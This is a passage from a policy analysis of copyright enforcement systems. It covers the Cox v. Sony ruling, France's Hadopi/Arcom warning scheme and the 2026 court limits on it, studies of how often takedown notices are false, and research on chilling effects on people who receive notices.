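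Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but for a narrower reason. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Fourth Circuit in $1 Billion Copyright Case* describes their view that Cox could not have intended to help the infringer because it knew which IP address was involved but not who had infringed. They also objected that the majority's rule left providers little reason to comply with section 512.

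A company that only provides internet access now has little legal incentive to disconnect users. Vicarious liability still exists, but a provider that charges a flat fee can rely on the appeal court's reasoning. Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox v. Sony Means*, another lawyers' commentary, holds that knowingly serving repeat infringers might still help to prove intent, though proving it would presumably require other evidence as well. A cautious provider may keep its policy because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress could rewrite the liability rules or make some of section 512's conditions mandatory. But a provider loses a monthly payment for every household it cuts off.

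The ruling also affects companies that host material. US hosts remove videos on notice because they fear lawsuits over what their users post, and those lawsuits are now harder to win. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies and online marketplaces liable for their users' infringements too. Lawmakers who want any of these companies to act on notices can no longer assume that the threat of copyright damages will make them do so.

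### Did the French warnings reduce piracy?

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith, Telang and colleagues, 2014) provides the most encouraging evidence. It compares sales on iTunes, Apple's music shop, in France and five other European countries before and after the French public became aware of the law. Song sales in France were 22.5% higher, and album sales 25% higher, than the other countries' sales would have predicted. The increase was larger for heavily pirated genres such as rap than for classical and jazz. It is not obvious why a new phone or a marketing campaign would have produced that pattern.

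But the rise began in 2009, when newspapers were covering the debate about disconnection heavily, and Hadopi did not send its first warnings until October 2010. The study therefore measured the effect of a well-publicised threat. It cannot show how a warning affects the person who receives it, or how long the effect lasts once people learn that hardly anyone pays a fine. The comparison with the other five countries also assumes that no other change specific to France affected pirated genres most.

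*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) surveyed about 2,000 French internet users on their downloading and how likely they thought they were to be caught. Those who thought detection more likely were no less likely to pirate, and the pirates among them did not pirate substantially less. Some of those who knew more about the law and the alternatives had moved from file-sharing, which Hadopi monitored, to streaming and direct downloads, which it did not. The survey was taken at one time, and respondents may not have admitted to piracy, but it measures the behaviour the law was meant to change more directly than iTunes sales do.

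Both results can be true, since some people may have bought more music while others found unmonitored ways to pirate it. Giblin (2014), in *Evaluating Graduated Response*, reviewed the schemes in seven jurisdictions, including France, New Zealand and the United States, and found little or no evidence that they reduced infringement or increased lawful sales.

In *Measuring the Impact of the Copyright Amendment Act on New Zealand Residential DSL Users*, Alcock and Nelson (2012) compared traffic on an internet provider's network before and after New Zealand's law took effect, instead of relying on self-reports. File-sharing fell sharply, but encrypted connections and remote-access traffic grew, which suggests that some customers had started to download through computers abroad.

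Arcom makes the strongest claim for the French scheme, reporting that the number of people using file-sharing in France fell 84%, from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025. It also reports that 75% of the people warned at each step do not reoffend, and that copyright owners sent 2.3 million reports in 2024, down from more than 14 million in 2018.

The 75% has the same weakness as the Rogers figures from Canada, because it counts people whom monitoring firms did not catch again. Arcom sends far fewer letters than it receives reports, and the law provides for a second warning only if the new infringement falls within six months, so a household that next shares a film in the seventh month is not counted as a repeat offender. The proportion is also the same at each step, which is odd. If warnings persuaded the people who were easiest to persuade, a smaller share of those left should stop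 at the next step. A constant proportion fits Sookman's explanation of the Rogers figures, that people have a fixed chance of getting caught again. The sterner wording of the later letters might also produce it, and Arcom's figures cannot separate the two explanations.

In Arcom's 2025 survey of people who had received a warning, 65% said they had cut down on illegal content, 57% said they had turned to legal services, and half said they had uninstalled their file-sharing software. They knew that the survey concerned warnings from a public authority, so they had a reason to overstate these changes. In addition, 39% said they had secured their wifi. Some of them may have learned from the warning that somebody else was using their connection, and a warning can help such people without any penalty behind it.

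### How much of the fall is streaming?

The firms that report IP addresses to Arcom cannot detect people who stream films, and neither can their counterparts in Canada. Faster connections have made streaming far easier than it was in 2009, and Arcom accepts that the shift to streaming may explain part of the fall in reports. Among people who use illegal services, the proportion using file-sharing fell from 73% in 2009 to 18% in 2025, while the proportion streaming or downloading directly rose to 80%. The 2009 figure for streaming and direct downloading is unclear, since Arcom's text gives 23% and its chart shows 39%.

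If 8.3 million file-sharers were 73% of the illegal audience in 2009, the whole audience was about 11.4 million. By the same method, it was about 7.2 million in 2025. Arcom also reports that the audience of illegal services fell by 35% between 2021 and 2025, which implies about 11.1 million in 2021. By these rough estimates, the number of people using illegal services hardly changed over the first 12 years of the three-strikes scheme, while file-sharing fell sharply. Nearly all of the fall in the total audience came after 2021, when a new law made it easier to block streaming sites and their copies, which does not involve warning anyone.

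The calculation combines rounded figures that Arcom may not have measured in the same way, and it doesn't show what would have happened without the law. More French people were online in 2021 than in 2009, so a constant number of pirates means a smaller share of internet users. Even so, most of the lost file-sharers, or people like them, seem to have ended up using other illegal services. The warnings may have pushed them there, as Arnold and colleagues' survey suggests, or better streaming sites may have attracted them anyway.

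Piracy has not continued to fall by every measure. In Arcom's surveys, 26% of people admitted to using illegal content in 2020 and 24% in 2024, and Satellifacts' *Arcom : derrière la stabilité de la consommation illégale de contenus sur internet* (2026) reports that the share is still about a quarter. Many people have moved to illegal subscription television, which 11% of French internet users said they used in 2024. Two thirds of them had started within the previous three years. A notice regime that depends on one technology for its evidence can work well against wrongdoing that uses that technology and still leave the total roughly unchanged.

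### The ruling of 30 April 2026

In 2019, La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and three other associations went to court over the decree that governs Hadopi's database. The Conseil d'État referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which answered them in 2024 in case C-470/21. The associations won on two points in April 2026.

The EU Court allowed a public authority to learn the name behind an IP address without asking a judge, even for a minor offence, because a name alone reveals little. The authority can learn more when it links the name to the works the person has shared. Musset (2026) points out in *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice* that a single film title may not mean much, but a list of them can reveal, for example, a person's sexual orientation. The Court therefore requires the authority to get permission from a court or an independent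 administrative body before making a third such link about the same person.

The Conseil d'État's decision, *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2026), requires this review to take place before Arcom sees the data, except in a justified emergency, and does not allow software alone to carry it out. The reviewer must be separate from Arcom, even though Arcom is an independent authority, because an applicant should not approve its own application. In a minor case, the reviewer must refuse access if it would let Arcom draw precise conclusions about the person's private life. The reviewer can approve access if the evidence points to serious crime. Gross negligence is a minor offence, so even if the government appoints a reviewer, that reviewer may refuse access in many of the cases that would now go to a prosecutor.

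The associations' other successful argument was about how internet providers store data. Providers must keep the records that link names to IP addresses strictly apart from customers' traffic and location data, on a secure system that another public body checks regularly. The culture minister told the court that France's four main providers already did this, but the judges replied that no law required them to.

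This condition also applies to the early steps. The Conseil d'État allowed Arcom to keep sending first and second warnings, but in minor cases Arcom may request a subscriber's name only if it has verified that the provider stores the data separately. Arcom does not have to verify this when the facts suggest counterfeiting grave enough to count as serious crime. The minister asked for 12 months to change the rules, and the court refused.

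Rees (2026), in *Hadopi : Matignon attaqué pour n'avoir pas respecté une décision de justice*, reported in September that the prime minister had still not repealed the provisions and that the four associations had returned to court to force the repeal. La Quadrature du Net (2026), in *Hadopi law (2009–2026)*, describes the procedure as stalled and Arcom as reduced to "a giant spam machine". The group is celebrating its own victory, but its description is close to accurate. Without a reviewer, Arcom can warn people but cannot identify them again when they ignore the warnings, so France now has something close to Canada's system, except that a public authority writes the letters.

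### Checks that grow with the sanction

French courts have twice allowed warnings while restricting the steps that follow them. In 2009 the Constitutional Council allowed an administrative authority to send warnings but not to cut off a connection. In 2026 the Conseil d'État allowed two warnings but required outside approval for a further identification. New Zealand's lawmakers set a similar limit without a court forcing them to. The provider sends the notices, and only the Tribunal can order payment.

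The harm of a mistake grows at each step. Someone warned by mistake loses a few minutes and may worry. A mistaken fine costs up to €1,500, and a mistaken disconnection can leave a whole household unable to work or study from home. A check that would be wasteful before the first letter is therefore worthwhile before the penalty. It is also practical there, because so few cases get that far. In France in 2024, reviewing every case bound for a prosecutor would have meant reading 1,610 files, while reviewing every first warning would have meant reading 77 times as many.

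The EU Court also reasoned that each report adds to what the authority knows about a person, so the intrusion grows even if nobody pays a fine. An intermediary that keeps a file of complaints about a user should therefore decide in advance how much it may collect before someone independent must review the file.

Before the Supreme Court's ruling, the appeal court's decision against Cox exposed American providers to enormous damages if they did not disconnect subscribers over notices that no judge had examined. Disconnection was the heaviest sanction available but had the weakest check, and the provider making the decision knew only an IP address. The Supreme Court removed most of that pressure by narrowing providers' liability, but it did not give subscribers a right to a hearing. A US provider can generally still disconnect a household over unproven notices under its own terms of service.

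A reviewer at the last step also has to check the earlier reports. Suppose a café owner in Lyon gets two warnings because a monitoring firm recorded the wrong IP address, and then a customer does share a film over the café's wifi. Someone who checked only the third report would find it accurate and approve the case, even though this was the first real infringement on that connection and the law allows a referral only after a third. The reviewer can catch the mistake only if the authority has kept the evidence for all three reports.

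## How often notices are false and what lowers the rate

Nobody knows how many copyright notices are as wrong as the first two against the café owner in Lyon. Software handles most notices without anyone comparing the claim with the material. The accused user could point out a mistake but may never learn of the notice, because US law does not require a search engine to tell a page's owner that it has dropped the link.

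Studies of the problem also differ in what they count. If an anti-piracy firm sends one notice listing 100 web addresses and one address leads to the wrong film, the error rate is 1% counted by address but 100% counted by notice. A "false" notice may be one that points to the wrong work, omits something the law requires, targets a lawful use, or only drew an objection from the user. Each definition produces a different percentage, so a percentage means little unless the definition is given with it.

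### Reading the notices by hand

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) came closest to measuring errors directly. The notices that the Lumen database collected from May to October 2013 contained more than 108 million requests, most of which asked a company to remove one web address. The researchers and a team of law students examined 1,826 of these requests, chosen at random, and compared the work named in each with the material at the address.

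In 4.2% of the requests, the copyrighted work clearly did not match the material targeted. A notice for songs by the singer Usher pointed to a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for the television series *Girls* pointed to an episode of *New Girl*. Another, for the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, pointed to the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent". At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests had the wrong target, although given the sample size the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 7 million.

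A larger group of requests, 28.4%, raised clear questions about their validity. The most common problem, in 10.6% of requests, was that the web address made the disputed material hard to find, often because it led to a list of many works. At least 4.6% did not identify the copyrighted work. Another 7.3% concerned possible fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, such as for criticism or teaching. A few complained about something other than copyright, such as a trademark. Urban and colleagues concluded that these requests needed human review, not that all of them were invalid, so 28.4% is not the share of notices that are false.

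The researchers drew a second sample of 1,732 requests from those sent to Google's image search. The senders were mostly individuals and small businesses without automated systems, and 70.2% of their requests were questionable. One woman, whom the researchers called Ella Miller, had sent 52.9% of the sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. Excluding her requests, 36.8% were questionable.

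Miller lived in Sweden and was in a dispute over modelling photographs of her. Most of her requests targeted posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. She may have had a genuine grievance, but a copyright notice was the wrong way to pursue it. Copyright notices were attractive because US law gives Google a strong reason to act on them and largely protects it from lawsuits over other people's defamatory posts. If an AI company handles one kind of complaint much better than the others, people will probably file the others under that heading too.

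### Objections to the 28.4%

*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a critique on Nova Southeastern University's copyright website, points out that Google helped pay for the research. Urban and colleagues disclosed this and stated that no funder had directed the work or seen the results before publication. The critique also objects that nearly all the notices had gone to Google. The researchers had warned that their findings do not extend to notices sent elsewhere, but several news reports ignored the warning. Some reports also claimed that the team had reviewed all 108 million requests.

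The critique's objection to the image sample is less convincing. The objection is that the researchers should have drawn another sample when they saw how much of it came from one person. A random draw of 1,732 requests is very unlikely to take more than half from one sender unless she sent about half of the total. Redrawing until she was absent would have hidden a real feature of the system, and the researchers reported the figures both with and without her.

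Its strongest objection is that the 28.4% combines clerical slips, arguable legal questions and possible abuse. It also disputes the fair-use category, which consists largely of remixes and cover versions that often require a licence. Without that category, at least 21% of the requests would still be questionable.

Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, treats the study's figures as an upper limit on the rate of false notices. Reviewers looked at the web pages months after the notices, when many pirated files had gone, and the pages that survived were more likely to be lawful. However, the reviewers could not see the material in 26% of cases, and they assumed that those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise, which was the assumption most favorable to the senders. Leaving those cases out would have raised the share of clear mismatches from 4.2% to about 5.7%. The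 risk of overcounting is more serious for pages that changed between the notice and the review, particularly lists of search results, because a correct notice could then look wrong.

An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter, published in 2006, covered 876 notices, mostly written by people rather than software, and found that 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim. The two studies did not sort errors in exactly the same way, but there is no sign that automation made the typical notice much worse. Automation did multiply the number of notices, and therefore the number of mistakes.

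### Errors that software can find

Seng used software to check about 3.3 million notices sent to Google between 2011 and 2015, rather than reviewing a sample. Each notice contained one or more complaints, usually one per copyrighted work, and each complaint was supposed to list the addresses of infringing copies. The software could detect empty fields but could not judge fair use.

The study found that 5.5% of the notices contained at least one complaint with no description of the work, and 9.8% contained at least one with no address. A complaint without an address accuses nobody, so these errors do less harm to accused people than the figures suggest. Seng suggests that some of the missing addresses may result from caution, because some senders' software may have deleted doubtful addresses just before sending and left the empty complaint behind.

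Another test was to look for requests about sites that no longer worked. The US government shut down Megaupload, a large file-sharing site, in January 2012, and several similar sites closed or stopped sharing files soon after. Senders later reported 2.74 million addresses on these sites. That was only 0.23% of all requests, but a sender that had opened the address would have noticed the problem. Eleven of the thirty largest senders made no such requests, so the mistake was avoidable, but one firm, DtecNet, made more than a million.

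Seng also found faulty notices that Google had approved. In 2011, NBCUniversal sent 169 notices naming one of its own employees as the copyright owner. They covered 132,299 addresses, of which Google rejected 2.4%, about its usual rate at the time. The links may well have led to pirated films, but Google had not noticed that the stated owner was wrong.

### Disputes on YouTube

YouTube lets anyone report a video through a web form and reserves more powerful tools for copyright owners it has approved. The most powerful, Content ID, compares every new video with recordings that film studios, music labels and others have supplied. When it finds a match, it can block the video automatically or pay the copyright owner the video's advertising revenue.

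TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest figures. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the 2025 web-form requests to be "a likely false assertion of copyright ownership", over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. YouTube's own report on the second half of 2023 breaks the requests down by tool:

| Tool | Abusive requests | Invalid requests | Removals that uploaders contested |
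|---|---|---|---|
| Web form, open to anyone | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of an owner's videos | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise web form, for approved bulk senders | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

YouTube calls a notice "abusive" when its reviewers believe the sender deliberately made a false claim, for example by impersonating a celebrity, attacking a competitor, or copying someone's video and claiming to have made it first. It usually calls a notice "invalid" when the sender misunderstood the law or left something out. The figures include only what the reviewers noticed, so a well-forged claim counts as genuine.

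In the first half of 2021, 8.6% of requests made through YouTube's web form were abusive and 6.5% were invalid, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. By late 2023 the abusive share had fallen by more than a quarter, while the invalid share had hardly changed. YouTube seems to have deterred some abusive requests without reducing honest mistakes.

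Uploaders contested 9.9% of web-form removals in 2025, or about 267,000 counter-notices. This is not an error rate either. In late 2023, YouTube refused to forward 75.8% of counter-notices because they lacked required details or gave no valid reason, such as when uploaders wrote that they had credited the copyright owner. Other people with a good defence may stay silent, since a counter-notice reveals their name and address to the person accusing them. Either effect could be large or small, so the true error rate could be above or below 9.9%.

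Content ID has the lowest dispute rate. Of the 2.5 billion claims in 2025, uploaders disputed 12.8 million, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million. The claimant reviews each dispute first, and the uploader wins if the claimant withdraws the claim or doesn't answer within 30 days. YouTube does not judge the disputes. Some claimants may have let correct claims lapse because a video earned too little to be worth the trouble.

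Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from these numbers since YouTube first published them in 2021, and the numbers are consistent with both. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took them as proof that overblocking is real. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) stressed that only 0.5% of Content ID claims led to a dispute and that the share of unjustified claims depends largely on who sends them.

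Neither reading accounts for the people who didn't object. In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by privately uploading several thousand videos and comparing its decisions with the music's copyright status. The system flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone, which the researchers blame on copyright trolls, people who claim rights in music they do not own. It also missed 45% of the videos it should have flagged.

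The 45% is the chance that a lawful video is flagged, not the share of claims that are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people upload videos with music, and 900 of them infringe copyright. At the measured rates, Content ID would flag 495 of the 900 infringing videos and 45 of the 100 lawful ones. About 8% of its claims would be false, even though nearly half of the lawful uploaders had received one. The real mix of uploads is unknown, and the researchers chose their test music to probe the system, so the 8% only illustrates how a regime can be mostly accurate and still treat lawful users badly.

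### Google Search and Canada

Google took no action on roughly 3% of the five billion addresses reported to its search engine in 2025. It did not remove all of the other 97%, because many of them were not in its index, as TorrentFreak reports. A notice about a page that is not in the index does the page's owner no immediate harm, but it is not an accurate complaint about a search result.

Canada has no comparable figures, because providers there forward notices without judging the claims, and no agency collects the notices for study. The best-documented problem is the content of the letters. In January 2015, within days of the new law taking effect, the American firm Rightscorp was sending Canadians notices that mentioned damages of up to US$150,000 per work and offered to settle for a fee. That figure came from US law, whereas a Canadian court can award at most C$5,000 for all of a person's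 non-commercial infringements. A notice could therefore be correct about the infringement but seriously misleading about the damages, and the recipient's own internet provider had delivered it.

In December 2018, Parliament banned notices from including demands for money, offers to settle, requests for personal information, or links to any of these. Providers do not have to forward a notice that breaks the rule, but the Act sets no fine for the sender, and some senders carried on as before. To enforce the ban, a provider has to spot the offending paragraph, which was difficult for providers such as TekSavvy, whose staff had to open many notices by hand. A rule about the content of notices works much better if senders have to use a form that has no space for a demand.

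### Sworn statements and penalties

Under American law, senders must promise that their notices are accurate, and almost all do. In Seng's data up to 2012, only 0.02% of notices lacked a signature or a required statement, while notices were hundreds of times more likely to lack a description of the work or an address. The senders' software can add the promise to every notice automatically, whether or not anyone has checked the claim. Both Seng and Urban and colleagues propose extending the penalty of perjury from the sender's authority to the claim itself. That would increase the risk for senders who lie deliberately, but prosecutors would still have to be willing to pursue a case over a single removed video.

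The main penalty is section 512(f) of the copyright statute, under which anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages this causes, including legal fees. *Lenz v. Universal Music* showed its limits. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing to a Prince song, and Universal had YouTube take it down. She got it restored with a counter-notice and then sued.

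The federal appeals court ruled in 2015, and again in an amended opinion in 2016, that a copyright owner has to consider fair use before sending a notice. But the owner needs only an honest belief that the use was unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable. A sender can therefore be liable for never considering fair use, but not for considering it and getting it badly wrong. Lenz could seek a token sum without proving any financial loss. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after the notice.

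This standard is a poor fit for mistakes made by software. Seng considers every request about a closed site a knowing misrepresentation, relying on a 2004 decision that also covered senders who should have known better. Under *Lenz*, however, a firm could answer that it sincerely trusted its program. The file-hosting company Hotfile had more success against Warner Bros., because a court found evidence that the studio had knowingly reported files it had no right to remove, including a free program that did not compete with its films. Hotfile had the records and lawyers for such a case because the studios were already suing it, but someone who loses one home video has neither.

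Urban and colleagues would make it easier to win damages for false notices and would increase the amounts. Nova Southeastern University's critique argues that small copyright owners would then pay for clerical errors. The concern is fair because individuals and small businesses sent most of the questionable image requests. Penalties can be limited to senders who knew the claim was wrong or who repeat a mistake after a warning, and better forms can catch clerical errors before notices are sent.

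### Forms

Forms have the clearest measured effect. In 2013, 9.57% of the notices to Google that Seng checked had a complaint with no description of the work, but only 0.048% did in 2015. He suggests that Google had tightened its submission rules. Complying took senders almost no effort, and nobody lost the right to complain.

Google's online form did not ensure that the claims in notices were true. In the 2013 sample that Urban and colleagues read, every request had come through the form, and hardly any lacked a signature or contact details. Yet 15.4% still raised questions about whether the notice met the legal requirements, nearly always because it failed to identify the work or the material properly. A form can require an address, but a separate check is needed to find out that the address leads to, for example, the 280th page of search results for estate agents.

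Some of those further checks also take little effort. Seng proposes that senders confirm that each address works and give the date on which they tested it. This would have stopped the requests about Megaupload, at least from honest senders. It would not have caught the *House of Usher* mistake, because that address worked and someone would have had to open the page and look. A form for AI complaints could likewise have software confirm that a link opens or that a named model exists, and have a person read the claim. This approach is untested for AI.

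Forms can also cause errors. Some people writing to Google did not understand its request for the location of the infringing material. One answered, "It's only on your server", and others swore at the company. Someone reporting a single stolen photograph may not know the term "URL". Asking for a screenshot, or putting a report button next to the material, would remove the need to ask for a location.

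### Vetted senders

In YouTube's figures, approved bulk senders made no requests that reviewers considered abusive, but part of the gap between them and users of the open form comes from who applies for approval. A film studio with a legal department has little reason to impersonate a celebrity and would probably behave no worse on the open form. The comparison therefore does not show how much approval improves any given sender's behavior.

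Vetting senders also does less to prevent careless notices than malicious ones. In Urban and colleagues' main sample, 28.4% of requests were questionable, and members of Google's trusted programme sent 95.4% of all requests. In Seng's data for 2015, trusted senders accounted for 98% of the complaints without an address. They send most of the notices, so they would be expected to make most of the mistakes, but approving them did not prevent these.

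A mistake by a trusted sender can also spread further. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover to Content ID. The system then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA, which had filmed it. One bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, whereas a false claim on the web form affects one or a handful.

The intermediary has to keep sampling an approved sender's notices, and continued approval has to depend on the results. YouTube, for example, reviews partners' access and removes faulty reference files. Vetting cannot cover people who will only ever send one notice. YouTube approved 7,626 owners for Content ID in 2025, while 295,531 people and companies used the web form. A charity that reports AI-generated abuse images every week could earn trusted status, but a parent reporting one image could not, and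 shouldn't need to.

### Fees and suspensions

New Zealand lets internet providers charge copyright owners up to NZ$25 for each notice they process. A fee makes mass sending expensive, but it applies equally to accurate and inaccurate notices, and no study has measured its effect on the error rate. The effect also depends on the size of the fee. If Google charged one cent per address, Link-Busters would have owed $32 million for its 3.2 billion reports in 2025, while a photographer reporting ten copies would have owed ten cents. A fee of NZ$25 could deter the photographer but not a studio with a valuable film.

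Charging senders only for wrong notices would target the problem more precisely, but someone would have to decide which notices are wrong. At present, the way senders are paid often encourages inaccurate notices. Seng notes that copyright owners use the number of requests as a main measure for paying anti-piracy firms, so a firm can profit from reporting an address on a site that has closed.

A company can suspend a sender without setting a penalty for each error. Google expelled two firms from its trusted programme in 2012 for repeatedly sending inaccurate notices. Seng believes, from the notices in Lumen, that one of them was leakID, which worked for Microsoft. Microsoft kept using leakID for another year, until it reported Microsoft's own website for piracy. Expulsion had ended the firm's bulk access to Google, but its other customers were not told and it could still send notices to other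 companies. Urban and colleagues propose a central archive of notices. This could supply a shared record of bad senders, which would have made the firm's reputation harder to escape.

Suspension is less effective against senders who have no reputation to lose. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools, but common abusers include people who use false names and email addresses, and they can presumably open another account. Seng proposes a slow lane, where notices from senders with a bad record wait for closer checking while everyone else's go ahead. This is gentler than a ban, because a sender with a poor record may still be right the next time. But if new senders start in the fast lane, an impersonator can return to it under a new name. If they start in the slow lane, a first-time victim waits behind professional senders. An intermediary can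 reduce that unfairness by considering the gravity of the harm as well as the sender's history when choosing which notices a person reads first.

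## Chilling effects on people who receive notices

Even an accurate notice can deter lawful activity. Suppose a woman uploads ten videos a month. Four are copied films, and six are her own reviews with short clips that the law allows her to use. After a notice about one of the films, she stops copying films, but she is also nervous enough to publish only four reviews a month. Only the two missing reviews are a chilling effect, because the law intends her to stop copying films.

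The legal theorist Frederick Schauer, whose 1978 account later researchers have built on, treated the chilling effect as a form of deterrence. The same fear can therefore stop one person from doing both lawful and unlawful things. Someone counting the woman's uploads would see them fall from ten to four, but would have to watch the videos to learn that only two of the six missing ones were lawful.

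Her reviews could also disappear even if she isn't afraid, because the company that hosts them might delete them to avoid a lawsuit. The two problems have different remedies, since a clearer letter might reassure a nervous user but wouldn't change the company's incentives.

### What people expect they would do

Penney (2019), in *Privacy and Legal Automation*, surveyed more than 1,000 people about how they would react to a hypothetical notice and studied 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received real ones.

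Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked 1,212 American internet users in March 2014 to imagine several situations. In one, they received a legal notice threatening them over something they had posted. In the others, they learned of a vaguely worded law against cyberbullying, of surveillance by the government or an internet company, or of a friend who had received a notice about illegal downloading.

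| Situation | Less likely to write about certain topics | Less likely to share their own work | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 72% | 81% | 59% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Cyberbullying law | 39% | 34% | 69% | 42% |
| Friend's notice | – | – | 76% | 77% |
| Company surveillance | – | – | 61% | 65% |

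The article elsewhere gives 77% for the effect of a personal notice on searching. This matches the figure for the friend's notice, so the 59% is probably correct.

The sharing column is the best evidence of a chilling effect, because it covers photos, songs and posts that respondents had made themselves, which are nearly always lawful to share. The searching column is harder to interpret, because someone who becomes more careful after hearing about a notice for illegal downloading may only have stopped looking for pirated films.

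These answers are predictions, and people often misjudge what they would do. They may overstate their fear because the question has just drawn attention to a threat, or understate it because they have never had such a letter. The respondents were volunteers from a paid online platform, and nearly all of them were online several times a day. Each considered the same activities under different threats, so the ranking of the threats is more reliable than the percentages. The survey supports the claim that a personal notice frightens people more than a general law does, but it cannot show that three quarters of recipients would write less, or how long the fear would last.

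Women were more affected than men by the personal notice, but not by government surveillance. Penney measured the gap with gamma, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no association. Gamma was 0.19 for reluctance to write, meaning that among pairs of one man and one woman who answered differently, the woman gave the more fearful answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The gap was smaller for searching (0.13) and for sharing one's own work (0.09). Women were also slightly less likely to say they would contest a mistaken notice. According to the 2019 article, notices probably affect poorer people more, but in the 2017 survey income had no significant link with the reaction to a notice.

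The 2019 article also concludes that informing people of their rights can soften the chilling effect. The 2017 survey supports part of this, since respondents who rated themselves more familiar with internet law were more willing to contest a mistaken notice (gamma = 0.34), a stronger link than for any other characteristic tested. It is unclear whether they were also less afraid to speak. One passage of the article suggests that legal knowledge makes people more aware of the risks, and another that it makes them feel less threatened. People who already know the law may also be more confident for other reasons. A company could test the idea directly by adding a plain explanation of the recipient's rights to a random half of its notices and comparing what the two groups do.

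### What happened after real notices

*Chilling Effects in the Internet Age*, Penney's doctoral thesis at Oxford, describes a study of real notices. Penney randomly selected notices from the Lumen database that Google and Twitter had received between January 2012 and July 2013, then visited each blog and account to see what had happened to the reported material.

| What Penney found | Google blogs | Twitter accounts |
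|---|---|---|
| Reported material still online | 12% | 3.4% |
| Only the reported material gone | 43% | 56% |
| User had deleted, moved or locked the blog or account | 13% | 11% |
| Company had suspended the blog or account | 32% | 29% |

Penney treats material that stays offline as a sign that its author was too intimidated to restore it. This is a weak measure because the sample included only notices that the companies had already acted on, so all the material had been offline at some point. The author may have been afraid, but may also have accepted that the material was copied, missed the email or posted the same thing elsewhere. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these users would have closed their blogs without a notice.

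Penney also judged whether each user had a defence, usually fair use. Where only the reported material was gone, the user had a likely or possible defence in 28% of the blog cases (about 60 blogs) and 38% of the Twitter cases (about 106 accounts). Counting only likely defences, there were about 24 blogs and 42 accounts. A chilling effect is most plausible in these cases. Among users whose material was offline, those with a strong defence were no less likely to have closed their accounts than those with a weak one. Penney interprets this as fear outweighing legality, but it would also happen if most recipients never thought about the law.

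The best field evidence comes from *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2023), which recorded what people posted instead of asking them. The study compared more than five million tweets from 9,818 accounts before and after they received automated takedown notices. On average, people tweeted less after a notice, and their daily number of tweets, which had been rising, began to decline. The odds of seeing either change by chance alone were below one in a thousand, which makes a real drop likely but does not show that it was large.

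Fear is only one possible cause of the drop. People are more likely to receive a notice when they are posting more than usual, and their activity would tend to fall afterwards anyway. Some of the missing tweets may have been infringing ones, which the law is meant to prevent. In an interview with Lumen, Penney, who also worked on this study, dates the notices to January and February 2020, so the start of the pandemic may also have changed people's habits. A comparison with similar accounts that by chance received no notice would help to separate these causes.

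### Companies that remove material to be safe

Researchers can test a company's caution by sending it a false complaint. In a Dutch test published in 2004, a researcher posted an 1871 text by the famous Dutch writer Multatuli, with a note on the page that the work was out of copyright, and then complained in the name of an invented copyright owner. Seven of ten internet companies still removed or blocked the page. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) describes this test and others with similar results.

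Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies uploaded in 2012, many of which should have been protected by copyright exceptions. Within four years, 40.8% were gone, some after copyright notices. According to Fiala and Husovec, changes in the legality of parody did not affect the removal rate, which depended on what copyright owners wanted. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, some companies began removing everything reported to them after automated notices overwhelmed their small legal teams.

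Fiala and Husovec recreated these incentives in a laboratory with 148 students at Tilburg University. In each pair, one student played the company and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering yes stood for removing the material, and no for keeping it. Half of the mazes had a solution. The other student played the accused user, who had longer to study the maze and lost four of ten tokens whenever the company removed the material.

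Each time the company wrongly kept something, its risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. Wrongly removing something cost it nothing unless the user complained. A complaint cost the user two tokens and the company one, and had only a one-in-four chance of taking effect and letting the company reconsider.

The companies became less accurate with practice, getting 28% of decisions wrong in the first 15 rounds and 42% in the last 15. In those last 15 rounds, 72% of the mistakes were wrongful removals. The users learned that complaining was nearly useless, and contested 12% of removals in the later rounds, down from 20%.

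Some pairs then played with an added rule that let a user whose complaint had failed pay five tokens to take the case to an outside body. If the user won, the body reversed the removal, the user received eight tokens and the company had to pay. Users in this group contested 44% of removals, and 75% of cases ended with the right outcome, compared with 58% without the outside body. Companies earned less and users earned more, while the total stayed about the same.

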